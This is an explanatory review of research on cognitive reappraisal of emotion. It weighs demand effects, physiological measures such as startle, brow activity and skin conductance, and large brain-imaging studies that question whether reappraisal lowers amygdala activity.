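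Gross and John accept that suppression is sometimes the best or only option, for example when events move too quickly for a person to reappraise them. A nurse who feels disgusted while changing a dressing can keep a calm face at once and think about the wound differently later. The calm face helps the patient whether or not the nurse's disgust fades, but the amputation experiment did not measure that kind of benefit.

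People may also do best if they can both show and hide emotion. After the attacks of September 2001, George Bonanno and colleagues tested how well students in New York could exaggerate or conceal their feelings on request. Students who were good at both were less distressed by the end of their second year at college. The study measured ability, whereas the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire measures habit, so someone who can hide emotion well but rarely does would get a low suppression score.

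## Does reappraisal change the emotion or only the report of it?

In the invented example of the picture task, Ben's average rating fell by 1.0 point when the cue told him to "decrease" his emotion. Suppose he really felt 0.6 points better and took off another 0.4 because he thought the experimenter wanted a lower number. The measured effect would be 1.0, and his ratings would not show how much of it was a demand effect.

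Ben isn't necessarily lying. If he can't tell whether he feels a 3 or a 2, the instruction may lead him to choose the 2. He has also just worked hard to feel better, so he may assume that he does.

The effect on ratings can be large. In *Attentional Deployment Is Not Necessary for Successful Emotion Regulation* (Bebko, Franconeri and colleagues, 2014), 83 people gave unpleasant pictures an average rating of 4.65 out of 7 when they responded naturally and 3.44 when they reappraised, a d of about 1.15. *Re-analysis of picture-based cognitive reappraisal experiments* (Abraham, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) combined trial-by-trial ratings from 27 experiments to test how robust the effect is and how many participants a study needs to detect it. In one set of simulations, the kind of trial (looking or reappraising, for example) had a highly significant effect on ratings in every test. The researchers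 used experiments they had access to, many of them from connected laboratories, so the 27 are not a random sample of the field. More importantly, a demand effect could have influenced the ratings in all of them.

In the reanalysis, people rated a picture slightly higher when it followed a negative one, but the increase was smaller if they had reappraised the negative picture. This is harder to explain by demand, because participants have no obvious reason to lower their rating of the next picture to please the experimenter once the instruction has changed. But people also tend to choose a number close to their last one, so a low rating could carry over without any change in feeling.

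### Changing or hiding what participants expect

The most direct test would be to tell some participants that the researchers expect reappraisal to work, tell others that they expect it to fail, and see whether the participants' ratings change to match. Researchers have done this for the facial feedback hypothesis. *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects* reports three experiments, with 250, 192 and 131 participants, in which students in Kenya and the United States made happy, angry and neutral faces. Some were first told that the researchers expected the poses to influence their emotions, and others were told the opposite. These expectations changed the size of the poses' effect but did not explain all of it.

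Participants may be more likely to report what they think the experimenter wants in reappraisal studies than in studies of posed facial expressions. An experimenter can ask someone to pose a face without naming an emotion, but asking them to "decrease your negative response" reveals the desired result.

Research on pain gives a reason to worry that reappraisal changes only the report. In *The dynamics of pain reappraisal*, participants who tried to make a pain feel worse by reinterpreting it rated it as more intense and unpleasant, yet only one brain region responded more strongly. The researchers suspected a demand effect. They also cite studies in which people were less likely to report a change in feeling when they didn't know that regulation was the goal. That could mean that knowing the goal biases ratings, or that people regulate less when nobody has told them to.

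Another check is to ask people to imagine using a strategy and predict how they would feel. *In (visual) search for a new distraction* used this method to compare reappraisal with a form of distraction. If the predictions differ from the ratings of people who actually use the strategies, those ratings probably don't just repeat a common expectation. A match would be less informative, because people may predict their own reactions accurately.

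Wu, Winkler and colleagues (2012), in *Appraisal frames of pleasant and unpleasant pictures alter emotional responses*, hid the purpose of their experiment. They told participants that they were measuring skin conductance and didn't mention emotion regulation or facial expressions. Participants heard a short description before each picture. For unpleasant pictures, this was either neutral, such as "This is a poster for an upcoming action movie", or negative, such as "This is a serial killer who has murdered 6 people". The researchers analysed data from 20 people.

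Participants felt worse after the negative descriptions, and their brow muscles were more active. But the brow result is weak. It was significant only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction, and the broader analysis found no overall effect of the descriptions on the brow. The difference appeared about half a second after the picture and lasted about a second. The descriptions supplied the interpretation, as Lazarus's soundtracks did, so participants didn't have to reinterpret anything themselves.

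### Startle

The startle response is the hardest of the common measures to fake. Jackson, Malmstadt and colleagues (2000) showed in *Suppression and enhancement of emotional responses to unpleasant pictures* that it weakened or strengthened when people were told to suppress or enhance their emotion. Among the 44 people whose data Zaehringer and colleagues later included in a meta-analysis, trying to reduce the emotion lowered the startle response by about one standard deviation (d = −1.04) compared with trying to maintain the emotion.

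This result is less relevant to reappraisal than it seems, because participants could use whichever strategy worked best for them, provided that they didn't create a different emotion or think about something unrelated to the picture. Some probably reappraised, but others may have tried to block the feeling. Participants had the same choice in all five samples from which Zaehringer and colleagues calculated an average startle effect of −0.62. Effects in these samples ranged from −0.09 to −1.04.

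*Cognitive Reappraisal of Negative Affect* (Ray, McRae and colleagues, 2010) tested reappraisal specifically. Fifty-three women viewed 81 negative and 81 neutral pictures. Depending on the cue, they tried to increase or decrease their negative response, or were simply aware of it and responded naturally. Each picture stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and on many trials a burst of noise sounded three or seven seconds after the picture appeared. The women practised aloud first so the experimenter could correct anyone who was distracting herself or just hiding her expression.

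The researchers also tried to reduce the pressure to give the expected answers. They told the women that regulating emotions was difficult, asked them to be honest, and said they would later ask how much effort each picture had taken. This gave the women an acceptable way to admit they had failed.

Ratings followed the instructions for both kinds of picture. The table shows the average muscle responses, in standardised units, across negative and neutral pictures.

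| | Increase | Respond naturally | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brow activity** | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| **Startle response** | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When the women tried to feel worse, their startle response grew stronger, even for neutral pictures such as household scenes, in which they had to imagine a threat. Reinterpreting a situation can therefore affect a reflex that people can hardly control. But trying to feel better did not weaken the reflex, although the women reported feeling better. Eippert and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in 2007.

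Ray and colleagues suggest several explanations for the difference. Jackson and colleagues compared reducing an emotion with *maintaining* it, which may have kept the emotion artificially strong in the comparison condition. Ray and colleagues asked people to respond naturally, which sets a lower baseline. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Golkar and colleagues, in one of the startle studies in the meta-analysis, told people in the comparison condition not to regulate and still found an effect of −0.47. Their participants could also choose their own strategy, so the difference may lie in the strategy rather than the wording.

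Effort may also have offset a calming effect. The women found it harder to decrease their response to negative pictures (3.67 on a scale from 0 to 7) than to respond naturally (2.39) or increase it (2.46). But increasing their response to neutral pictures was almost as hard (3.56), and their startle response rose in line with the instruction. The women also heard more than a hundred bursts of noise, so their blinks may have become too weak or too variable to show a small difference.

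Startle therefore gives good evidence that people can worsen their emotional state by thinking, but uncertain evidence that reappraisal can improve it. The reflex also responds to attention, and some studies of emotion regulation suggest that it varies more with arousal than with unpleasantness, so a weaker blink would not by itself show that a person found a picture less unpleasant.

### The brow muscle

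Brow activity did fall when Ray's participants tried to feel better. Zaehringer and colleagues found an average fall (d = −0.32) across nine samples, with lower activity during reappraisal in eight of them. This is the best physical evidence that reappraisal reduces unpleasant feeling. But people can also relax their brows on purpose, or without noticing as they try to look the way they think they should feel.

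The timing of the change is a clue. Kreibig and Gross showed participants unpleasant pictures and recorded activity in the muscles used for frowning and smiling. Participants viewed each picture for eight seconds, then spent another eight either viewing it as before, giving it a neutral meaning ("neutralise") or giving it a positive one ("transform").

| Instruction | Brow muscle | Smile muscle |
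|---|---|---|
| **Keep viewing** | Stayed active | Stayed low |
| **Neutralise** | Fell from 1.5 seconds | No change |
| **Transform** | Fell from 1.0 seconds | Rose from 3.5 seconds |

Times count from the start of the instruction, and changes are relative to people who kept viewing. When participants looked for a positive meaning, the best fit to the data was a fall in unpleasant feeling, followed after about two seconds by a rise in pleasant feeling, rather than a steady exchange of one for the other.

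Kreibig and Gross (2024) found a similar order in reverse in a companion experiment with pleasant pictures, reported in *Temporal dynamics of positive emotion regulation*. When participants gave the pictures a negative meaning, both muscles began to change at 1.5 seconds, but the best-fitting path was mostly a loss of pleasant feeling until three seconds and mostly a gain in unpleasant feeling after that.

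Someone who wanted to look cheerful could smile at once instead of waiting 3.5 seconds. The delay makes more sense if people first have to find a positive meaning and then respond to it. The two goals also had separate effects. People who neutralised a picture relaxed their brows without smiling, which is evidence against a general attempt to look pleasant. But a participant who thought of something positive before putting on a smile would show the same delay, so the timing makes posing less likely without ruling it out.

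In Ray's experiment, the women's ratings and brow activity barely rose and fell together from one picture to the next, as we might expect them to if both track the same feeling. The average correlation was 0.17 when the women responded naturally, 0.12 when they tried to feel better and 0.05 when they tried to feel worse. Both measures change with the instruction, but neither is a good substitute for the other on a single trial.

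### Sweat, heartbeat and pupils

A fall in skin conductance during reappraisal would be strong evidence against a demand effect, because people can't directly control their skin conductance. Individual studies have found falls, rises and no change. Zaehringer and colleagues identified 78 studies of people trying to reduce negative emotion. They pooled results from 68 of these studies, with 4,474 participants, analyzing each strategy and measure separately.

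The table gives their main results. A negative d means the response was lower during regulation than in the comparison condition. I², the measure of heterogeneity, is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Values above 50 per cent usually count as notable.

| Measure | Samples | Average d | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
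| **Startle** (own choice of strategy) | 5 | −0.62 | −1.02 to −0.22 | 47% |
| **Brow activity** | 9 | −0.32 | −0.55 to −0.10 | 43% |
| **Heart rate** | 28 | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 | 22% |
| **Skin conductance level** | 26 | −0.07 | −0.21 to 0.08 | 71% |
| **Skin conductance response** | 12 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | 33% |
| **Pupil size** | 8 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.31 | 70% |
| **Finger pulse size** | 8 | −0.02 | −0.52 to 0.50 | 89% |
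| **Finger temperature** | 8 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.37 | 22% |
| **Depth of breathing** | 8 | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.02 | 0% |

All rows except the first are for reappraisal. Skin conductance *level* is the average over a period, while skin conductance *response* is the size of a brief peak.

Of the measures of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as sweating and heartbeat, only heart rate fell significantly, and by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect may be even smaller, because heart rate was the one significant result for which the researchers found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished.

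Only some of the autonomic measures in Zaehringer and colleagues' table gave inconsistent results, although they describe the autonomic results as inconsistent overall and the muscle results as consistent. Most studies found that reappraisal had little or no effect on heart rate or the skin conductance response, and these results varied less between studies than those for brow activity. The results conflict for skin conductance level, pupil size and finger pulse. For skin conductance level, the effects in individual samples ranged from −0.87 to 1.13.

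Part of the explanation is that brow activity reflects unpleasantness, while skin conductance and pupil size reflect arousal, which mental effort can also raise. Someone searching for a better interpretation may therefore feel less distress and still sweat more. This may have happened to 40 young adults who watched sad films in a study by Lohani and Isaacowitz. When they reappraised, their brow activity fell (d = −0.30) but their skin conductance rose (d = 0.56).

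Effort probably affects pupils too. They were wider during reappraisal in seven of the eight samples, though the average increase was not significant. The exception was a group in Bebko's research, whose pupils were narrower. The researchers took this as a sign of less arousal, while others have taken wider pupils as a sign of successful, effortful reappraisal. If researchers can count either result as success, pupil size can't show whether reappraisal worked.

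The speed of the response and laboratory practice also matter. A startle blink follows the noise within milliseconds, so researchers know exactly when to look for it. Skin conductance takes seconds to peak, and the response to one picture can overlap with the response to the next. All the startle studies processed their signals in nearly the same way, but the baselines in skin conductance studies varied. Some were taken before the instruction, and others after it, before the picture or during a neutral film. Some studies reported no baseline.

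Zaehringer and colleagues tested whether four features of a study could explain why studies disagree about skin conductance level during reappraisal: whether the same people took part in both conditions, how long each trial lasted, whether participants saw films or pictures, and how the researchers worded the comparison instruction. None of these made a significant difference.

These results neither confirm nor refute a demand effect. We would expect small autonomic changes if participants only said they felt better, but also if they did feel less distress while the effort of reappraising kept them aroused. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a comparison task that takes as much effort as reappraisal but doesn't change the meaning of the picture. The results do rule out a large, general calming of the body in the tasks used so far.

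### The late positive potential

The late positive potential should also be hard to fake. An early experiment by Hajcak and Nieuwenhuis (2006) seemed to support reappraisal strongly. The late positive potential shrank when people reappraised unpleasant pictures, and larger reductions went with larger falls in reported emotion.

Later results conflict. *Neural characteristics of cognitive reappraisal success and failure* describes several experiments in which the wave shrank, others in which it grew, and some with no effect. It tended to grow in more recent studies in which people began to reappraise as soon as the picture appeared, perhaps because of the effort. In *The neural correlates of emotion processing and reappraisal as reflected in EEG*, negative pictures produced a larger wave than neutral ones, as expected, but reappraisal did not reduce it. When people reappraised, the difference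 between negative and neutral pictures lasted until the picture disappeared. Otherwise, it ended sooner.

These conflicts are easier to understand if the wave tracks significance, as Hajcak and Foti (2020) argue, rather than distress. A person who reappraises a photograph has to keep thinking about it, so the picture may become less distressing but still matter just as much to the task.

Playing a description before the picture avoids this difficulty, because participants only have to listen and look. Wu and colleagues took their descriptions of unpleasant pictures from an experiment by Foti and Hajcak (2008), in which negative descriptions led to a larger brain response than neutral ones. The effort of reappraising can't explain that difference. As with the brow, though, the experimenter supplied the interpretation.

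Some of the conflicting results may also be due to chance, which is why *Emotion regulation or dual task?* combined samples of 73 and 34 people. Simulations had shown that a study needs at least 50 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of less than one microvolt, and that adding people helps more than adding trials.

*Mapping the Digital Mind* (2026), a meta-analysis of 14 studies with 824 participants, reported that reappraisal reduced the wave by d = −0.65, with no heterogeneity. But the studies' results are suspiciously similar. Even if reappraisal had exactly the same effect in every laboratory, chance would make the results differ, and Q, the usual measure of how much they differ, should be around 13. The published value is 0.93, which would occur by chance only about once in 400,000 times. Together with the failures and reversals elsewhere in the literature,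 this suggests an error in the data or the calculation, so the estimate of −0.65 is not a safe guide to the size of the effect.

### Looking away

Distraction is another rival explanation, besides demand. A participant told to reappraise might instead look at a dull corner of the picture. The person would really feel better, and might relax the brow too, but from being distracted rather than from reinterpreting the picture.

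This worry grew after 2007, when van Reekum and colleagues found that older adults' eye movements accounted for part of the difference in their brain activity during reappraisal. Urry (2010) tested the idea by controlling where people looked. Participants kept their eyes on a small square in an emotional scene while the rest of the image was partly faded. The square framed either an arousing part of the scene or a dull one.

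Bebko and colleagues report that reappraisal lowered brow activity when people had to look at an arousing area compared with a dull one. If reappraisal worked by looking away, it should have failed when people had to look at the arousing area. Ratings of how intense the emotion felt did not depend on where people looked.

Fixing someone's gaze on one spot is unnatural, and Urry had no group that could look freely. Bebko and colleagues therefore had 84 people follow a small circle that moved around each picture for ten seconds, stopping twice at each of three places. The circle led them to the most upsetting areas in half the negative pictures and to neutral areas in the other half. Another 84 people looked wherever they liked. About half of each group reappraised, and the rest hid their expressions.

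| Group and viewing condition | Responding naturally | Regulating | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reappraisal**, looking freely | 4.71 | 3.41 | 1.30 |
| **Reappraisal**, following the circle | 4.60 | 3.46 | 1.14 |
| **Suppression**, looking freely | 4.63 | 4.40 | 0.23 |
| **Suppression**, following the circle | 4.35 | 4.22 | 0.13 |

Following the circle made no significant difference to either strategy. Among the people who reappraised, ratings fell by 1.23 points when the circle led them to upsetting areas and by about 1.0 point when it led them to neutral ones, and that difference was not significant either. (The second figure relies on the group's overall average, because one of the published means appears to be a misprint.)

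The comparison between the two viewing groups is weaker than it would be with fully random assignment, because the people who looked freely took part in earlier academic terms than the others. The comparison between upsetting and neutral areas does not have this problem, since the same people saw both. People can also ignore something directly in front of them, so controlling where they look does not fully control their attention. Still, the results make it unlikely that reappraisal works mainly because people look away.

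These results are weaker evidence against demand effects, because ratings were the only measure of emotion. Participants could lower their ratings to please the experimenter wherever the circle went. The suppression group provides only a partial check. Its members barely changed their ratings although they were also "regulating", so the word alone did not lower the ratings. But they were told to hide a feeling, not to reduce it, so they had less reason to think the experimenter wanted lower ratings.

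Bebko and colleagues defend participants' ratings of their feelings by arguing that people report current feelings more accurately than the causes of their behaviour. They also cite studies in which people whose ratings changed more showed larger physical changes. This makes it less plausible that participants only pretended their feelings had changed, although an especially cooperative participant might both lower the rating and relax the brow.

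Reappraisal probably does reduce unpleasant feeling, because brow activity falls in most studies and a demand effect on ratings would not normally explain that. We don't yet know how much of the change in ratings is genuine. Brow recordings also pick up talking, squinting and stray electrical signals, and this noise would bring d closer to zero even if every participant reported their feelings perfectly. The gap between the d of 1.15 for Bebko's ratings and the −0.32 for brow activity therefore can't simply be attributed to demand.

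## What does brain imaging show about reappraisal?

Functional MRI seemed to offer a way past the doubts about ratings, because people could hardly lower their amygdala activity during reappraisal just to please an experimenter. Scans might also show how reappraisal works and why it brings some people more relief than others. By the 2010s, most researchers accepted that regions of the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, select a new meaning for an upsetting event and reduce activity in the amygdala. Large studies published since 2024 support parts of this account, but not the claim about the amygdala.

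### How the textbook account arose

In one of the earliest experiments, Ochsner, Bunge and colleagues scanned 15 people (*Rethinking Feelings*, 2002). Participants looked at each photograph for four seconds before the word "Attend" or "Reappraise" appeared beneath it for another four. "Attend" meant being aware of their feelings without trying to change them. "Reappraise" meant interpreting the photograph so that it no longer upset them. For each participant, the researchers analysed only the most upsetting third of the negative photographs, because the others had not reliably activated emotion-related regions.

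For these photographs, the average rating of negative feeling fell from 3.48 to 1.90 when people reappraised. Activity rose in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the brain, and in a prefrontal area near the midline. Activity fell in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes and helps represent how pleasant or unpleasant something is.

The evidence for the amygdala was weaker. Its activity did not change significantly at the threshold the researchers used for the whole brain (p < 0.001). They found a decrease in the right amygdala at a looser threshold (p < 0.005) and in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. They had good reason to look more closely because they had predicted a decrease, but the evidence was modest for what became the best-known finding in the field.

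Wager, Davidson and colleagues (2008), in *Prefrontal-Subcortical Pathways Mediating Successful Emotion Regulation*, tested whether prefrontal activity brings relief by acting on deeper structures. They scanned 36 people, whose average rating fell from 3.60 to 2.65 when they reappraised. A region in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, low on the outer side, became more active in people who reported more relief. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether the amygdala or the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in reward, could explain this link. The indirect effect is again the product of two steps, from the prefrontal region to the deeper structure and from that structure to relief.

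| Route | Prefrontal region to deep structure | Deep structure to relief | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Through the nucleus accumbens** | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| **Through the amygdala** | 0.57 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

People with a larger prefrontal response also had larger responses in the accumbens and the amygdala. A larger accumbens response was associated with more relief, while a larger amygdala response was associated with less. The association between the prefrontal and amygdala responses was positive (0.57), but it should have been negative if the prefrontal region quietens the amygdala. Wager and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal region helps to generate emotion as well as regulate it.

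Buhle and colleagues found more support for the textbook account when they combined 48 imaging studies in *Cognitive reappraisal of emotion* (2014). Reappraisal consistently activated prefrontal and parietal regions involved in controlling thought, along with the side of the temporal lobe, which helps store the meanings of words and things. It also reduced activity in the amygdala on both sides of the brain. They suggested that people use the control regions to change what a picture means to them, and that the new meaning then lowers amygdala activity.

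*The VLPFC-Engaged Voluntary Emotion Regulation*, a 2023 study, describes a possible division of labour between prefrontal regions. When Maya thinks about her rejection by the architecture firm, her dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher on the outer side, would keep several explanations in mind. Her ventrolateral prefrontal cortex would select the one about the temporary worker and hold back the thought that she did badly.

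### Four patterns of brain activity

In 2024, Ke Bo, Tor Wager and colleagues analysed brain scans from two much larger samples, of 182 and 176 people. The scans came from earlier research by Peter Gianaros at the University of Pittsburgh, according to Dartmouth, where Bo and Wager worked. Participants had viewed or reappraised unpleasant pictures, such as bloody scenes and frightening animals.

Bo's team compared looking at negative pictures with looking at neutral ones to find brain regions involved in generating emotion. They then compared reappraising negative pictures with just looking at them to find regions involved in regulating emotion.

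To conclude that a region takes part in only one of these processes, researchers need evidence that it does not take part in the other. A non-significant result can't provide this, so Bo's team used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. A factor of 0.1 means they are ten times as likely if there is no effect, and a factor near 1 means they are about equally likely either way.

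The researchers found four systems.

| System | Negative picture instead of neutral | Reappraising instead of looking |
|---|---|---|
| **Front of the prefrontal cortex** | No change | More active |
| **Frontal and parietal regions and the insula** | More active | More active |
| **Mostly deep structures, including the amygdala** | More active | No change |
| **Regions towards the back of the cortex** | More active | Less active |

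The first row supports the textbook account because it suggests that some prefrontal regions contribute to reappraisal but not to the initial emotion. These regions also support abstract thought and thinking about the distant future. The second row shows the overlap that psychological constructionists expect, and the regions in that row may contribute to appraisal in general.

The third row contradicts the textbook account. The amygdala responded to unpleasant pictures just as much when people reappraised them. Reappraisal instead reduced activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Bo told Dartmouth, "It's really the cortex that is responsible for generating people's emotional responses". That goes further than the evidence, which suggests that people can feel better without a fall in overall amygdala activity but doesn't show that the amygdala contributes nothing to the feeling. A scanner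 averages over huge numbers of cells, so it could miss groups of cells whose activity changes in opposite directions.

Bo's team also compared their maps with 36 studies of where different brain chemicals bind. Regions involved in regulation were rich in receptors for serotonin, cannabinoids and opioids. Wager suggested that drugs acting on these receptors might affect people's ability to regulate emotion. This is reasonable to test, but the overlap alone does not show that the receptors are involved in reappraisal.

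### Can a scan show who is good at reappraising?

If prefrontal activity calms emotion, as the textbook account holds, people with more of it should be better at reappraising. Researchers therefore looked for this link. Bo's team reported one, and Carvalho (2026), in *Emotion Regulation and Brain Mechanisms*, described growing evidence that lateral prefrontal activity reflects how well people regulate their emotions. Later the same month, Sicorello and colleagues published a much larger test of the link.

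Sicorello and colleagues compared three common measures of how well a person reappraises: questionnaire scores, the fall in ratings during the task, and the fall in amygdala activity. They registered their plans in advance and used 40 datasets from 32 research teams, with up to 2,175 healthy participants. Nine of the datasets were unpublished, and most teams had not yet run these analyses, which reduces the risk that they contributed only results they liked.

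| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fall in ratings and fall in amygdala activity** | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 1,377 |
| **Fall in ratings and questionnaire score** | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 1,397 |
| **Fall in amygdala activity and questionnaire score** | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.06 | 1,833 |

Only the correlation of 0.08 was statistically significant. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 0.6 per cent, so knowing how much Ben's amygdala activity fell would be almost no help in predicting how much better he said he felt. A single study would need 1,105 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this correlation, but the typical study in an earlier review of such research had 25.

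The questionnaires mostly measure how often people reappraise, which may explain part of the mismatch. But three of the teams, with 444 participants, also asked people how *well* they reappraise. These answers were closely related to reported habits (0.67) but barely to the fall in ratings (0.05). People who thought they were better at reappraising showed a slightly smaller fall in amygdala activity (−0.12).

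Prefrontal activity was also almost uncorrelated with questionnaire scores and with the fall in ratings. The researchers measured average activity in two networks that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to regulating emotion. All the correlations were 0.03 or smaller, in samples of about 2,000 people, and Bayes factors strongly favoured no relationship.

They also searched the whole brain, dividing it into about 180,000 small cubes called voxels. They found no voxel where more activity during reappraisal was significantly associated with a larger fall in ratings. In the few significant associations, more activity went with a smaller fall. This is difficult to reconcile with Bo's finding about individual differences, although the two teams used different methods and Bo's regions only partly match the networks in the later study.

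### Responses across the whole brain

The strangest result, from the third measure, was that people whose amygdala activity fell more during reappraisal had less activity in the prefrontal networks, although the textbook account predicts more. Across participants, amygdala activity during reappraisal was positively correlated with activity in the two networks (correlations of 0.29 and 0.24) and in almost all of the rest of the brain. Only one of more than 170,000 voxels showed the predicted negative correlation.

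This could happen even if prefrontal activity does calm the amygdala. Suppose reappraisal has the expected effect in both Ben and Ana, but more strongly in Ben. Ana also breathes differently while she concentrates, which changes her blood flow and raises the signal throughout her brain by 0.5 units.

| | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefrontal change caused by reappraisal** | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| **Amygdala change caused by reappraisal** | −0.2 | −0.1 |
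| **Change throughout the brain** | 0 | +0.5 |
| **Measured prefrontal change** | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| **Measured amygdala change** | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Anyone comparing the measured changes would conclude that Ana used her prefrontal cortex more and calmed her amygdala less. Subtracting "look" trials from "decrease" trials removes whatever is the same in both, but not a shift that happens mainly in one kind of trial. It also doesn't remove differences in blood vessels that make all of one person's responses look larger than another's.

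Sicorello and colleagues also found signs of this problem in scans of 33 people from Wager's 2008 experiment. They divided the brain into 489 regions and found that the average correlation between two regions, across participants, was 0.58. The puzzling link between the prefrontal region and the amygdala in that experiment may therefore reflect how strongly each person's whole brain responded, and so may the link with the accumbens.

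The same thing happened in 18 small studies of pain, negative emotion and mental control, where the average correlation was 0.37. The difficulty affects any attempt to explain differences between people by the size of the response in one brain region, not just studies of reappraisal. Blood vessels and blood composition are likely causes, but the researchers did not measure how much each contributes.

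### One unusual dataset

The study's largest dataset had 235 participants and dated from around the first outbreak of COVID-19. Its results differed enough from those of the other datasets to change some of the conclusions.

Lower activity in a cluster of 86 voxels went with a larger fall in ratings when this dataset was included. Excluding it raised the number of voxels to 587, mostly in regions involved in movement, touch and attention. The average correlation in those voxels was only −0.11, but the result suggests that people who get more relief respond less in regions that prepare the body to act. There was no sign that they rely more on prefrontal control.

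The average effect of the instructions depended even more on the dataset. Sicorello and colleagues calculated this effect in their four largest samples, with 730 participants in total.

| | Negative picture instead of neutral | Reappraising instead of looking |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulatory network, all four samples** | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| **Regulatory network, without the unusual sample** | 0.18 | 0.08 |
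| **Amygdala, all four samples** | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Across all four samples together, the "regulatory" network was more active during reappraisal, as the textbook account predicts. But in three of the samples, with 495 people, any increase was so small that the Bayes factor of 0.90 left it uncertain whether there was one. The network responded more to the unpleasant pictures than to the instruction to reappraise them. However, an average over a whole network can hide changes in its parts, and Bo's team found prefrontal regions that became more active.

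Amygdala activity did not change with reappraisal (d = 0.01), which agrees with the finding from Bo's team. The Bayes factor of 0.03 means that the data were about 33 times more likely if reappraisal had no effect on the amygdala than if it had one. But the two findings are not fully independent, because two of the four samples, with 356 of the 730 people, came from Pittsburgh and appear to be the ones Bo's team had already analysed.

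The amygdala's response to the unpleasant pictures was also weak to begin with. If reappraisal had reduced it all the way to the level for neutral pictures, d would have been about −0.16. Ochsner's experiment had seemed to show such a complete reduction, and these results are evidence against it. But reducing the response by a fifth would give a d of only −0.03, which would be very hard to detect.

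The explanation may be the same as for the late positive potential, which also often fails to shrink during reappraisal. A picture can seem less bad but still matter just as much to the viewer.

### Decoders

Measuring one region at a time might miss a pattern spread across the brain. Researchers therefore train decoders, statistical models that estimate a person's mental state from activity in many places at once. A decoder multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. Sicorello and colleagues tested three published decoders on their largest samples, leaving out any that the developers had used for training.

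The first decoder was trained to predict how bad people said they felt. Its score rose sharply when people saw unpleasant pictures (d = 0.69). When they reappraised, they felt better, but the score rose slightly further (d = 0.15) instead of falling. The decoder may respond to the mental effort of reappraising as well as to distress.

*Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* (2026) describes another decoder, trained to distinguish reappraisal from other mental states. Its score rose during reappraisal, as intended (d = 0.30), but fell by more when people just looked at an unpleasant picture instead of a neutral one (d = −0.41). A low score could therefore mean that someone isn't reappraising, or only that they are upset.

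The last decoder had learned to predict who gets the most relief from reappraisal, but it did not predict this in the new samples. None of the three decoders' scores correlated more strongly than 0.06 with questionnaire scores or with the fall in ratings.

Even a decoder that works is hard to interpret, because it gives large weights to some voxels that contain no information about emotion but help it cancel out noise in other voxels. The reappraisal decoder study corrected for this before drawing conclusions about particular regions.

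### Why earlier studies found a fall in the amygdala

Small samples are probably part of the answer. *Executive and semantic processes in reappraisal of negative stimuli*, a meta-analysis from 2015, combined 21 studies with 437 participants, an average of about 21 per study. In a study of that size, an average change is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.46 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. If the true fall is tiny, most studies will miss it, and those that detect it will greatly overestimate its size.

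Small samples inflate results even more in studies of differences between people. With 25 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.08, every significant result is at least five times its true size. Ochsner's team reported a correlation of 0.81 between relief and activity in part of the cingulate cortex, based on 15 people. They had found that spot by searching the brain for high correlations, which inflates the figure further.

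Studies this small still appear. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Correlates of Cognitive Reappraisal of Negative Emotion*, published in October 2026, also had 21 participants. The researchers explained that scanning is expensive and that they had not calculated in advance how many people they needed.

Meta-analyses can add to the exaggeration because of how they combine studies. Most imaging papers report only peaks, the locations where a change was strongest and passed the threshold for significance. A typical meta-analysis tests whether peaks from different studies cluster in the same place. A study that finds no change in the amygdala contributes no peak there, so it hardly counts against the effect.

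In the 2015 meta-analysis, the cluster that included the amygdala came from 73 peaks in 13 studies. Researchers who expect a change in the amygdala may look harder for it, as Ochsner's team did with their looser threshold, and so report more peaks there than in regions where nobody predicted a change. Sicorello and colleagues avoided this by collecting complete brain maps, including weak and null results. But those maps showed how activity varied with each person's ability to reappraise. They estimated the average change in the amygdala from only the four largest of the 40 samples.

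Control instructions may matter too, as they may have with startle. When Ochsner's participants weren't reappraising, they had to pay attention to their feelings, which may have kept those feelings strong. Other studies ask people to respond naturally instead. None of the large studies compared these instructions, so we can't say how much of the early result the difference explains.

The large studies may also have missed a real fall in amygdala activity because of its timing. In *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation occurs only during the late trial window*, Pierce, Blair and colleagues (2022) followed activity through the whole trial instead of assuming when it would change. Reappraisal did not reduce amygdala activity while the picture was on the screen, but a reduction appeared later, during the rating, and was associated with greater relief.

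If Pierce and colleagues are right, researchers who analyse only the viewing period will miss the later fall in the signal. People may need several seconds to think of a new interpretation, and the blood signal adds a further delay. But participants were also rating their feelings at that point, so the fall could reflect rating rather than reappraisal. Researchers could leave out the rating on some trials and see whether the fall still appears.

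### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Scans can show that a region is active during reappraisal, but not that reappraisal depends on it. To test that, researchers have to change the region's activity and see whether reappraisal changes. Transcranial magnetic stimulation does this with brief magnetic pulses from a coil held against the scalp, which make the brain cells beneath it more or less active. Earlier experiments with magnetic or weak electrical stimulation suggest that both the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex contribute to reappraisal, according to *The VLPFC-Engaged Voluntary Emotion Regulation*.

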